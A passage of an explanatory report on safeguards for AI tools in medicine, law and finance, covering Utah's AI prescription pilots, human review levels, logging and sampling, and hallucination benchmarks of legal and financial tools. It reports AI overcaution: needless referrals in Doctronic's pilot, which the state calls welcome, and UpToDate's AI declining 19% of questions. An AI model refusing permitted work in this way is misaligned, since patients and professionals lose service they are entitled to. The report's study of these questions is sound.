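Doctronic's list is much longer than Nolla's. It covers 190 common drugs but excludes painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that some of the listed drugs, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need blood tests to be used safely. Even for a renewal, someone has to decide whether the drug still suits the patient. For that reason, the American College of Physicians (ACP) objected to AI renewals that no physician reviews at the time.

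The list of tasks a tool may perform also tends to grow. In *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, one of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that it hopes to add some injectable drugs once the system has proved safe. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than it faced at first. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy guards against this in its contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which requires written approval signed by all the parties for any change to the company's plan.

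### Declining and handing over to a person

A tool can decline to answer because its confidence is low, but many products also use fixed rules. A bank might stop its chatbot from answering any question about tax. Under Utah's agreement with Legion Health, a company that renews psychiatric prescriptions, the AI must hand the patient over to a licensed professional if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a person.

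Doctronic's first five months show how such rules can err in both directions. The company's own physicians reviewed the AI's decisions, and Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget report the results as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65, where the physician wanted more information |
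| Referred to a physician (280) | 193 | 87, where the physician thought the AI overly cautious |

A needless referral takes up a doctor's time and makes a patient wait, while a wrong renewal can injure someone. The state's AI office therefore called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. A founder of Doctronic said the company could tune the system to approve more requests. That would probably reduce the 87 needless referrals, but it could also increase the 65 disputed renewals. The results from the first five months would also no longer describe the system in use.

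Referral rules also work only on information the tool has. Researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, note that public materials don't show that Doctronic has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes, and that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." If a patient's kidneys have failed since her last prescription and she doesn't know it, a questionnaire won't reveal it.

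How a tool hands a question back to a person also matters. When a legal research tool finds no authority for a claim, it can show the lawyer what it searched for and the closest cases it found, so the lawyer doesn't have to start again as they would after a bare refusal.

### Letting fixed software carry out the transaction

If a bank customer types "move 500 to savings", a language model can turn the request into a form with four fields: transfer, $500, from checking, to savings. Ordinary banking software then checks the balance, asks the customer to confirm and moves the money.

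In 2025, Wells Fargo's chief information officer, Chintan Mehta, outlined the design of the bank's customer assistant, Fargo, to the technology publication VentureBeat. The bank's software removes personal details from a request before sending it to a Google model. The model identifies what the customer wants and what the request refers to, such as a savings account, and the bank's own systems handle the rest of the request.

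The model can't invent a balance under this design, because the balance comes from the bank's records, but it can still misinterpret the request. Fargo handled about 245 million interactions in 2024, so misinterpreting even 0.1% of them would have meant about 245,000 mistakes. With a confirmation screen, most such mistakes are only a nuisance if customers read it.

The design suits only requests that fit a form. "Should I repay my mortgage early?" doesn't, so the bank has to let a model write the answer, give an answer that staff have approved in advance, or pass the customer to a person. Much of what lawyers and doctors ask doesn't fit a form either, but parts of their work do. For example, to work out a filing deadline, a model could identify the court rule and the date the papers arrived, and a program could count the days.

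Prescription renewals fall in between because the rules are fixed, but the patient's answers may be vague or wrong. According to PYMNTS's *Utah Tests Allowing AI to OK Prescription Refills Without Physician Signoff*, clinicians define the rules, which cover things like the type of drug, how long the patient has taken it and whether there were bad reactions.

### Approval before anything is filed or sent

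When a tool writes free text, the usual safeguard is to have a professional read it before it takes effect. Morgan Stanley's Debrief, introduced in 2024, takes notes on a financial adviser's meetings with clients who consent. It drafts a follow-up email for the adviser to edit and send, and saves a summary in the client's record.

The adviser was at the meeting, so checking the draft is quick if it happens the same day. The client can object to an error in the email, but not to one in the saved summary. If the summary records that a cautious client wants risky investments, that error could influence advice for years. The summary therefore needs to be checked at least as carefully as the email, though an adviser in a hurry will pay more attention to what the client sees.

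Legal work is harder to check because the person who approves a document often wasn't present for the events it describes. A deposition, a witness's sworn testimony before trial, can run to hundreds of pages. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a prototype to help lawyers check summaries of depositions:

1. A language model extracts every self-contained fact from the transcript, with the page and line numbers.
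2. A second model grades how fully the summary covers each fact: fully, partly or not at all.
3. It also judges whether each citation in the summary is accurate and whether the cited passage is enough to support the statement.
4. The lawyer sees the transcript, the summary and the warnings side by side, and makes any changes.

In one example, the summary says a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited passage mentions the amount but not life insurance, so the prototype marks the citation as insufficient. A lawyer who searched the transcript only for "$10 million" would have found the figure and might have stopped checking.

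The list of missing facts is the prototype's most useful feature, since omissions are hard to find by reading a summary. But a model generates that list, and if the model doesn't detect a fact in the transcript, the prototype can't report it as missing. Farzi and colleagues set the prototype up with nine transcripts but don't report a test with lawyers. They cite an earlier study in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust and cut their editing time, but neither result means that the experts caught more errors.

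Showing a passage also doesn't make anyone read it. A law firm can require that in its own procedure. This is a made-up one for a court brief:

1. The drafting tool may cite only cases that its search has returned.
2. Software runs every citation through a citator and blocks the brief if a case is missing or overruled.
3. For each citation, the lawyer opens the judgment at the cited passage and records whether it supports the sentence in the brief.
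4. A second lawyer, who hasn't seen the draft, spends an hour looking for important cases that it leaves out.
5. The lawyer who signs the brief gets the record of these checks.
6. If anyone changes a sentence afterwards, the software reopens the check for its citations.

The third step addresses misgrounding and the fourth addresses omissions, neither of which a citator can catch. The sixth step is easy to forget, but lawyers often edit briefs until the last hour, and asking an AI tool to shorten a paragraph can change what the brief says about a case somebody has already checked. This procedure is also the kind of practical measure that the High Court in England has told heads of law firms to take.

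### A ladder of autonomy

These arrangements form a ladder, on which each step gives the tool more freedom:

| Level | What happens | Example | How a person can stop harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft only | A professional edits the output and carries out the action | An adviser sends an email that a tool drafted | By correcting the draft |
| 2. Action after approval | Software acts once a named person approves | A physician approves a prescription before the patient gets it | By refusing approval |
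| 3. Action, then review of every case | Software acts and a person checks later | A physician reviews each prescription within a week | By reversing the action in time |
| 4. Action, then review of a sample | Software acts and a person checks some cases later | A physician reviews one prescription in ten | By acting on complaints or spotting a pattern |

Moving from level 1 to level 2 makes approval easier, perhaps as easy as a single click. Before the move, a firm should check that reviewers still catch errors when using the new approval screen, and that the software does exactly what they approved.

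The step from level 2 to level 3 is the biggest. At level 2, a tool's error reaches a patient or client only if the reviewer misses it. At level 3, every error gets through, at least for a while. The evidence for moving to level 3 should therefore cover what the tool proposed before anyone corrected it. If a tool makes a serious error in 2% of cases and reviewers catch nine in ten, 0.2% of cases go wrong at level 2 and 2% at level 3. The firm also has to show that a late review can still help. A doctor can tell a patient to stop using a cream, but a bank may not be able to recover money that it sent to a fraudster.

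Before moving to level 4, the firm needs enough reviewed cases to show that serious errors are acceptably rare, and enough time for slow harms to appear. It also needs a plan to return the tool to an earlier level after a new model, a longer list of drugs or a serious incident, because the old results may no longer apply.

Many tasks should never go beyond level 2. For example, a lawyer certifies a brief to the court by filing it, so the review has to come first. Internal work can go further. The American Bar Association gives the example of a lawyer who tests a tool on some contracts before trusting its summaries of the rest, which is close to level 4.

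Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and others argue that AI prescribers should meet standards comparable to those for human doctors. A licensing exam would test rare situations that may not come up in a few hundred real cases. But exam questions are simpler than real cases, so an exam could only supplement supervised practice, as it does for doctors.

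### The acne pilot in Utah

Nolla Health's pilot began on October 5, 2026, will last a year and starts at level 2. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th and then checks a weekly sample, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company's own post, gives somewhat different details:

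| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | ABC News |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | One physician approves each prescription | Two physicians independently approve each prescription |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews cases daily, afterwards | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | Physicians review a sample weekly | A physician reviews 10% each month, and every referral or side effect |

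The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state, according to the company's post.

If 100 cases pass without a serious adverse event, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. After 500 cases, also without one, the limit is 0.6%.

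Even these figures overstate the evidence for the AI's safety, because physicians can stop its bad prescriptions in the first stage. If none of the first 100 patients is harmed, that is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. The AI's own safety record starts with patient 101, so by patient 500 it covers 400 people, and the limit is 0.75%.

The average can also hide a subgroup of patients for whom the AI is dangerous. If 2% of patients have a condition that rules out the usual cream, the first 500 patients would include about ten of them. Even if the AI treated all ten correctly, its error rate for such patients could be as high as 26%. Nolla can test these cases much faster with invented patients than by waiting for real ones.

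Doctronic faces the same problem with its many drugs. Nonalgorithmic reports that under Doctronic's design, physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* also describes 250 renewals per drug class, but followed by a 10% sample. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* mentions only the first 250 patients. If that meant 250 patients in total, spread evenly over ten groups, each group would have 25. If physicians found no errors among those 25, the upper limit on the group's error rate would be about 11%, compared with 1.2% for a full 250.

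Nolla would meet the 95% agreement target if physicians disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions, but in a sample that small, the true rate of disagreement could be about 10%. The company says that before the pilot, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations.

The outcome also depends on how Nolla counts agreement. In Doctronic's results, the first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, but either the first or the second physician considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Doctronic would fail a 95% target on the first measure and pass on the second. For a safety test, it makes more sense to count a case as a disagreement if either physician objects.

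100 or even 500 good cases wouldn't by themselves justify autonomous prescribing. The better argument is the company's point that acne treatment is well understood and low risk. Most wrong choices from a list of creams will lead to sore skin or weeks of useless treatment. Blood thinners would need a much longer record, because a wrong dose can kill.

Utah stresses that its agreement with Nolla is not an endorsement, and the agreement bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim or limit liability for harm from the AI's output. Doctronic's terms cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine, although the company carries malpractice insurance. The state can waive only its own rules, so it is unclear whether Nolla's app also needs FDA approval as a medical device. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the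 renewal pilot, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Logs and samples

At levels 3 and 4, reviewers depend on the tool's log. A useful log records the request, the information the tool had, the model version, the original output, any changes to it, and who approved the final version and when. If the log keeps only the final version, nobody can tell how often a professional had to correct the tool, which is the most important figure in deciding whether to move from level 2 to level 3.

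People also need access to records of the AI decisions that affect them. Doctronic's system logs every decision, but Utah exempted the company from the usual duty to keep each patient's medical record and provide it on request, according to researchers cited by Nonalgorithmic. Patients who suspect a mistake may therefore struggle to find out why the AI renewed a drug.

As volumes grow, checking everything becomes too expensive. The size of a sample matters more than its share of the total. A 10% sample of 200 prescriptions contains 20, and if all 20 are fine, the error rate could still be as high as 14%. A 10% sample of 20,000 contains 2,000, and if all of those are fine, the upper limit falls to 0.15%. A small service should therefore review a much larger share than a big one.

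Random samples are good for estimating an error rate but poor at finding rare errors. If one prescription in 1,000 contains a serious error and a physician reviews one in ten, then for every 10,000 prescriptions the physician will see about one such error and about nine will go unreviewed. Reviewing every referral and side effect, as Nolla plans to, should catch some of those nine. Reviewers should calculate the error rate from the random sample alone, because adding a set full of reported problems would make the tool look worse than it is.

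The choice of reviewer also matters. Doctronic's published figures come from its own physicians, and Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing them for the state. In 13 renewals, both physicians who reviewed the case disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. That is at least one in every 180 or so cases reviewed, since there were only 2,317 requests from January to September and physicians may not have reviewed them all.

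### What the limits cost

Limits make a tool less useful. The AI completed fewer than 600 of those 2,317 requests. The rest may include drugs that weren't on the list, cases it referred to doctors and requests that patients abandoned. In a test of medical tools, the AI version of UpToDate, a widely used clinical reference, declined to answer 19% of the questions, which could lead doctors to use other sources.

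"Elsewhere" may be a consumer chatbot that the employer hasn't approved. It will nearly always answer, and it may have no citator, no link to the firm's documents and no log the firm can inspect. If a strict tool halves the errors in the work it accepts but drives a fifth of the questions to a chatbot with a much higher error rate, the firm could end up with more errors than before and not see them in its statistics. A firm can reduce this risk by matching the checks to the task. It could reasonably require a partner's approval for a court brief, but requiring it for a list of meeting dates encourages people to bypass the system.

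Sign-off can also become a formality. Suppose a doctor signs 40 AI-drafted notes a day, and one in 200 contains a serious error. The doctor will see about one such note a week, among roughly 199 that are fine. Reading every note carefully takes discipline, especially if the clinic has booked more patients because the tool saves time.

High agreement figures can't show whether doctors read the notes they sign. A doctor who signed every note unread would agree with the tool 100% of the time and easily meet a 95% target. A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers see only the information the AI gathered. Alan Smith, a family doctor who heads the state's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that patients' health or circumstances have often changed when he sees them again after six months. Two physicians who read the same incomplete questionnaire will probably miss the same change.

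Clinics and firms can test their reviewers directly. They can have some physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, so that any agreement is independent. They can also plant realistic errors in a few drafts, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove any they miss before anyone uses the drafts. Both methods take some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

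## Tests of legal and financial tools

Outsiders can check a vendor's safeguards by asking the finished product questions and grading the answers. The best-known independent test of the research tools that most US lawyers use dates from 2024. Later tests mostly cover smaller vendors' products, systems that researchers built themselves, and general-purpose models working as agents. These later tests report hallucination rates from under 1% of answers to almost half, partly because the testers defined hallucination very differently.

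### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford University, assembled 202 questions about US law. They registered the questions publicly in March 2024, before the test, so nobody could accuse them of picking the ones the tools got wrong.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | A practice question for the bar exam |
| Law that varies by place or date | 70 | Whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult |
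| False premise | 22 | A request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote a particular opinion |

That spring they ran the questions on LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, on two Thomson Reuters products (Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research) and on GPT-4 without a database. Graders with legal expertise marked every response by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support a key point. They counted refusals, irrelevant answers and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Another grader independently marked 48 responses and agreed with the original verdict on 85% of them.

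| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The 17% figures come from 202 questions, so their margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate across all questions only because it so rarely gave a complete answer. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but Magesh and colleagues found that the direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters products weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

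Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those from Lexis+ AI averaged 219, so Westlaw's had more room for errors. If Westlaw had made errors at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, its longer answers would have raised the hallucination rate from Lexis+ AI's 17% to about 26%. Length therefore explains roughly half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

The tools also failed for different reasons. Magesh and colleagues compared the faulty answers with the documents each tool had retrieved. Poor search contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw's tool, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. Westlaw's tool often found the right case but misread it. One answer gave the opposite of the US Supreme Court's decision in Robers v. United States. Another described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing the US Supreme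 Court on federal law, which no state court can do.

Westlaw's tool also repeated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw's citator had flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard against citing overruled cases also removed the only citation that would have led a lawyer to the error.

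### The dispute over the figures

Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research and gave the team access only after the first version of the results came out, so the only Thomson Reuters product in that version was Ask Practical Law AI. This tool was an awkward choice for the test because it searches practical guidance, not cases and statutes, and many of the questions were about particular cases. That is a good excuse for incomplete answers but not for false ones. The company also marketed the underlying library for general legal research.

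LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool after the test and said that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Even if the company kept that promise, most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe would remain, because those errors are about what real cases decided.

Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, objects more broadly in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* that the study was already out of date when it appeared, because it didn't cover newer models and methods. He calls people who still cite it against vendors in 2026 "foolish and cringe". He thinks today's tools are much better, but that it is equally foolish to believe any new method has ended hallucinations.

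Charlotin is right that nobody should quote 17% or 33% as a current rate. AI-Assisted Research appeared to run on GPT-4, which is several generations old. But he gives no newer rate for these products. Testers can still use the study to identify errors to look for, such as reversed holdings, a party's argument reported as the court's, and rules from the wrong level of court.

### AI products against lawyers

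*VLAIR*, an October 2025 report from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared four AI products with human lawyers. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied 200 questions on US law, with model answers and sources. In July 2025 Vals put the questions to ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from one US firm answered the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing who or what had written it.

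The graders scored responses on accuracy (50% of the score), authoritativeness (40%) and appropriateness (10%). Authoritativeness measured whether the response cited relevant law that was still valid. Appropriateness meant that a lawyer could send the response to a client or colleague with little or no change.

The AI products scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy and the lawyers scored 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average for the specialised products. The specialised products did better on sources, averaging 76% compared with ChatGPT's 70%. On all three criteria combined, the AI products scored between 74% and 78% and the lawyers scored 69%.

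The accuracy score is the percentage of available points a tool earned, which can differ from the percentage of its answers that were right. Graders gave a response three points if it was fully correct, two if it reached the right conclusion but contained a minor error or omission, one if its flaws were serious enough to make it unreliable, and none if it was wrong or missing. A tool that earned three points on 40 questions and two on another 60 would score 240 points out of 300, or 80%, although 60 of its answers contained an error or omission. A tool that got 80 answers completely right and 20 completely wrong would also score 80%. Vals did not publish a separate hallucination rate that would help a law firm tell these tools apart.

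The scoring also favoured long answers. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofits, the lawyers briefly stated the general position and scored 18%, while the AI products explained the exceptions and scored 80% or more. Vals acknowledges that the lawyers may have lost points for being brief. The lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI products, which matters more for hallucination risk because graders gave a zero for a substantively wrong answer as well as for no answer.

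The lawyers scored 100% on a California question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker", which they recognised as terms from securities trading. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, in some cases because they mistook it for a question about real estate, an error that a citator wouldn't catch.

Vals reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they did better. Those figures imply an average AI lead of about 21 points, but the overall scores put the AI products only 5 to 9 points ahead. Vals may have calculated the margins in some other way, so the overall scores are safer to quote.

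The tools seldom declined to answer. Midpage and ChatGPT each reported eight times that they couldn't find the right documents, and Alexi did so twice. ChatGPT often went on to answer from memory, and the graders sometimes gave those answers partial credit. That grading is generous for a test of legal research, since a tool is most likely to invent a citation when it answers from memory.

### The missing market leaders

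Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis took part in the Vals legal AI research evaluation. The legal publisher vLex entered its Vincent AI and then withdrew, telling LawNext that the test wasn't designed for enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one "big player" took the test and then decided not to release its results.

Vals lets any vendor withdraw before publication, which helps persuade companies to take part but biases the results. If ten vendors enter and the three with the worst scores withdraw, the published average will be higher than the average for all ten. Vals also discloses that at least one participant is its customer. Blind grading protects against favouritism towards a customer, but it doesn't correct the bias from withdrawals.

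An earlier Vals report, from February 2025, did include CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters's AI assistant. It covered tasks such as extracting information from documents and summarising them, but not legal research, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. LexisNexis withdrew from that report, saying that an upgrade with its new assistant, Protégé, had made the analysis out of date, according to *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). Law firms will therefore struggle to find an independent hallucination rate for legal research with CoCounsel or Protégé.

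Vals AI has since tested newer general-purpose models on law, but not legal products. Its *Immigration Bench* has 262 expert-written questions on US immigration law. On October 28, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 75.4% accuracy. Its error rate isn't a hallucination rate, but the score suggests that even a very recent model needs checking on specialised law. A product that adds a legal database to the same model could do better or worse.

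### Eight research systems

In August 2026 Das and colleagues published a more detailed test, but of systems built for research. They combined keyword search and embedding search with four language models. Experts had validated the 317 questions, which covered the GDPR in English and Luxembourg's civil code in French. Software split each answer into claims and compared them with the evidence.

The table shows the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim, under both the ordinary measure and the strict one, which counts only contradicted claims.

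| Search method and model | GDPR, ordinary | GDPR, strict | Civil code, ordinary | Civil code, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword, GPT-5 | 20.1% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 16.6% |
| Keyword, GPT-4 | 30.9% | 14.7% | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| Keyword, Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 20.8% | 41.1% | 27.9% |
| Keyword, Llama3-8B | 29.5% | 20.8% | 45.8% | 24.4% |
| Embedding, GPT-5 | 36.2% | 5.3% | 22.0% | 20.8% |
| Embedding, GPT-4 | 20.1% | 11.4% | 9.5% | 14.8% |
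| Embedding, Mixtral-8x7B | 21.5% | 10.7% | 13.7% | 20.2% |
| Embedding, Llama3-8B | 48.3% | 24.1% | 32.1% | 27.9% |

The hallucination rate for GPT-5 with embedding search depends heavily on the definition used. On the GDPR, 36.2% of its answers contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, but only 5.3% contained a contradicted one. Some of the unsupported claims may well have been true, but a lawyer would still have to check them because the system's sources didn't support them.

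The strict rate, however, is higher than the ordinary rate in 5 of the 16 comparisons. This should never happen, because every contradicted claim also counts under the ordinary measure. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the strict rate is twice as high. Das and colleagues don't explain this. Until they do, the ordinary rates are the better guide, and a firm shouldn't choose between systems based on the strict ones.

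To check whether the results depended on their choice of questions, Das and colleagues had an outside legal expert write 142 new questions and tested six of the systems on them. The systems with Llama3-8B again did worst overall, and ordinary hallucination rates ranged from 4.2% to 42.3%. With embedding search, GPT-4 hallucinated in 4.2% of its GDPR answers and GPT-5 in 18.3%, so replacing an older model with a newer one doesn't always lower the rate.

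GPT-5 with keyword search also did worse on the new questions with false premises, such as the assumption that the GDPR requires companies to file their assessments in a public register. It made no errors on the original 13 false-premise questions but hallucinated in 31% of its answers to the expert's 26 about the GDPR. The original result was already weak evidence, since 13 error-free answers are compatible with an error rate of up to about 21%.

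Magesh and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, with the highest accuracy on false-premise questions. This may be partly because, on those questions alone, they gave a tool credit for refusing to answer if its response mentioned finding no relevant sources. The premises may also have differed in difficulty, since the claim that the EU requires a public register of privacy assessments is much more plausible than the claim that a pedestrian can steal sunlight.

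Das and colleagues conclude that questions from non-experts are particularly hard for these systems. Their evidence comes mainly from keyword search on the civil code, where Llama3-8B hallucinated in 26% of answers to questions in the style of a legal expert and 80% of answers to those in the style of an ordinary citizen. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, with 12% for expert-style questions and 3% for citizen-style ones. A law firm therefore can't assume that its lawyers' more precise questions will lead to fewer hallucinations.

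None of these systems is a product a law firm could buy, and they lack the extra checks that vendors advertise. Mixtral-8x7B, Llama3-8B and GPT-4 are all at least two years old. No expert reviewed the software's verdicts. The test is better evidence about how search methods and models interact than about how often a lawyer will encounter a hallucination in 2026.

### Agents answering financial questions

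The most detailed financial test, *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), uses current models and a much narrower definition of hallucination. Its 230 questions, 189 in Chinese and 41 in English, were selected from records of real requests. They range in difficulty from single facts, such as whether the Nasdaq 100 and QQQ are two different funds, to work such as a full company valuation.

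The tests covered agents, which can search, open web pages and run calculations before they answer. Each of the 18 configurations paired a model with a harness, the software that runs the model. The harness determines which tools the model can use, whether it searches and what the log records.

The test included a two-stage audit of each answer's factual claims. A model first split the answer into claims, leaving out forecasts, opinions and recommendations. An auditing model then looked in the agent's log for evidence behind each claim, such as a search result or a calculation. Where that evidence was missing, too thin or contradictory, the auditor consulted outside sources. Every claim ended up in one of four groups:

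| Outcome | Support in the log | Outside check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | Any result | Inflation averaged about 3% from 1915 to 1970. The agent copied this from someone's reading notes, but the book they summarise gives about 2.5% |
| Verified but ungrounded | No | True | A correct definition of the cost of capital that the agent hadn't looked up |
| Unverified | No | Unclear | Core properties yield 5% to 5.5% when interest rates are high |
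| Hallucinated | No | False | Pop Mart's shares were up 16.6% for the year. They were down about 17% |

In the Pop Mart case, the agent retrieved a report that the shares were down 18% but then wrote that they had risen.

Depending on the configuration, 0.03% to 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, and 0.9% to 47.0% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. The next table shows eight of the configurations. "Unconfirmed" counts hallucinated and unverified claims, and "not in the log" also counts true claims the agent hadn't looked up.

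| Model and harness | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with a hallucination | Unconfirmed claims | Claims not in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 32 | 0.03% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | 46 | 0.09% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, DSH | 47 | 0.31% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Pi | 56 | 0.20% | 10.9% | 2.1% | 14.3% |
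| Claude Opus 5.5, DSH | 47 | 0.80% | 21.7% | 9.4% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Codex CLI | 70 | 0.26% | 13.0% | 2.2% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 127 | 0.62% | 41.7% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Seed-2.1-pro, Trae Work | 49 | 2.13% | 47.0% | 28.1% | 99.0% |

On Pi, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash hallucinated only about one claim in 160, but its answers were so long that more than four in ten contained a hallucination.

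The definition keeps the claim rates low because it counts only claims that are both missing from the log and proved false. It excludes errors that an agent copies from a poor source, although these would mislead a bank's customer as much as an invented figure. It also excludes claims that the auditor could neither confirm nor refute. Under a measure that counts all claims without support, like the ordinary one Das and colleagues used, GPT-6 Astra's rate might have been closer to 16% than to 0.03%. That measure would be too harsh, however, because most of the unsupported claims were true.

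Incomplete logs can instead raise the measured rate. Zhou and colleagues had only partial records of what Seed-2.1-pro and another agent, DuMate, had retrieved. If a false claim came from a source missing from the log, the audit would count it as a hallucination even though it was grounded. These two agents had the highest claim rates in the test, 2.38% and 2.13%, which may therefore be somewhat inflated.

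The lowest rates are also sensitive to a few auditing errors. GPT-6 Astra's 0.9% is two answers out of 230. Financial experts agreed with the auditor on about 92% of a sample of claims that lacked support in the log, roughly as often as they agreed with each other. But with so few known hallucinations, two wrong verdicts could double the rate or reduce it to zero.

Zhou and colleagues also ran three models on each of three harnesses, the software around the model, to separate the effects of the two. After adjusting for differences between questions, the harness explained 28.6% of the variation in how many claims were true but ungrounded, and the model explained 8.8%. The model explained slightly more of the variation in overall quality than the harness did, at 3.7% against 2.4%. A bank that asks a vendor only which model it uses will therefore miss much of what determines whether answers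 are grounded in sources. The bank also needs to retest the whole product if the vendor changes the software but keeps the model.

Zhou and colleagues also scored how well each answer did its job, out of 100. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi ranked first until they deducted points for factual errors, which lowered its score by 7.6 points and dropped it to fourth. An answer can be thorough, well organised and relevant but still rely on a false figure, so a bank that rates a tool by how useful its answers seem may choose one that hallucinates often.

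Averaged over all configurations, the agents hallucinated in 12.2% of answers to the simplest questions and 19.6% of answers to the most complex. A bank chatbot that only looks up fees should hallucinate less often than these agents, but the test did not include any bank's own assistant.

A count of hallucinations also misses omissions. A tool with a hallucination rate of 0.03% could still fail to mention a tax penalty that an adviser's client needs to know about. NextLadder Ventures' *Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (2026) announces another test by Vals AI, of general-purpose models that give financial advice. As the title indicates, the leading models still left out critical details.

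### Real questions, users and updates

A tool's error rate on a test depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a tool hallucinates on 30% of hard questions and 2% of routine ones. Its rate will be 30% on a test of only hard questions, but 4.8% at a law firm where one question in ten is hard. Magesh and colleagues deliberately made their test difficult and say that it doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use. Only the vendors know what lawyers ask, and that changes as lawyers learn what the tools do well. Zhou and colleagues started from real requests but removed questions that depended on earlier ones, though such questions are common in bank chats.

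The tests also leave out the person who reads the answer. Vals sent each question as a single prompt, with no follow-up, and didn't test research for court filings. Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on the report, told Artificial Lawyer that public chatbots have caused the big problems in that kind of research.

A tool that makes more errors can be safer if its errors are easier to catch. Suppose one tool invents a case in 10% of its answers, and lawyers using a citator catch 95% of those errors. Errors then remain in 0.5% of answers. If another tool misstates a real case in only 3% of its answers but lawyers catch just half of those errors, they remain in 1.5% of answers, so the second tool would cause three times as many problems in court despite scoring better on the test.

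Products also change faster than researchers can publish. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Lexis+ AI's answers changed during testing, and Vals published its results three months after collecting the responses. An update may fix old errors or introduce new ones. A vendor could also fix a tool's answers to published test questions without making the tool more reliable in general, so Magesh and colleagues kept half of their questions private.

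A law firm or bank can do the same on a small scale by collecting 100 questions from its own past work, with answers its experts have already checked, and rerunning them after every update. A set that small can't show that errors are rare, but a jump from two wrong answers to fifteen would be a good reason to stop using the new version until the vendor explains the increase.

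## Tests of medical tools

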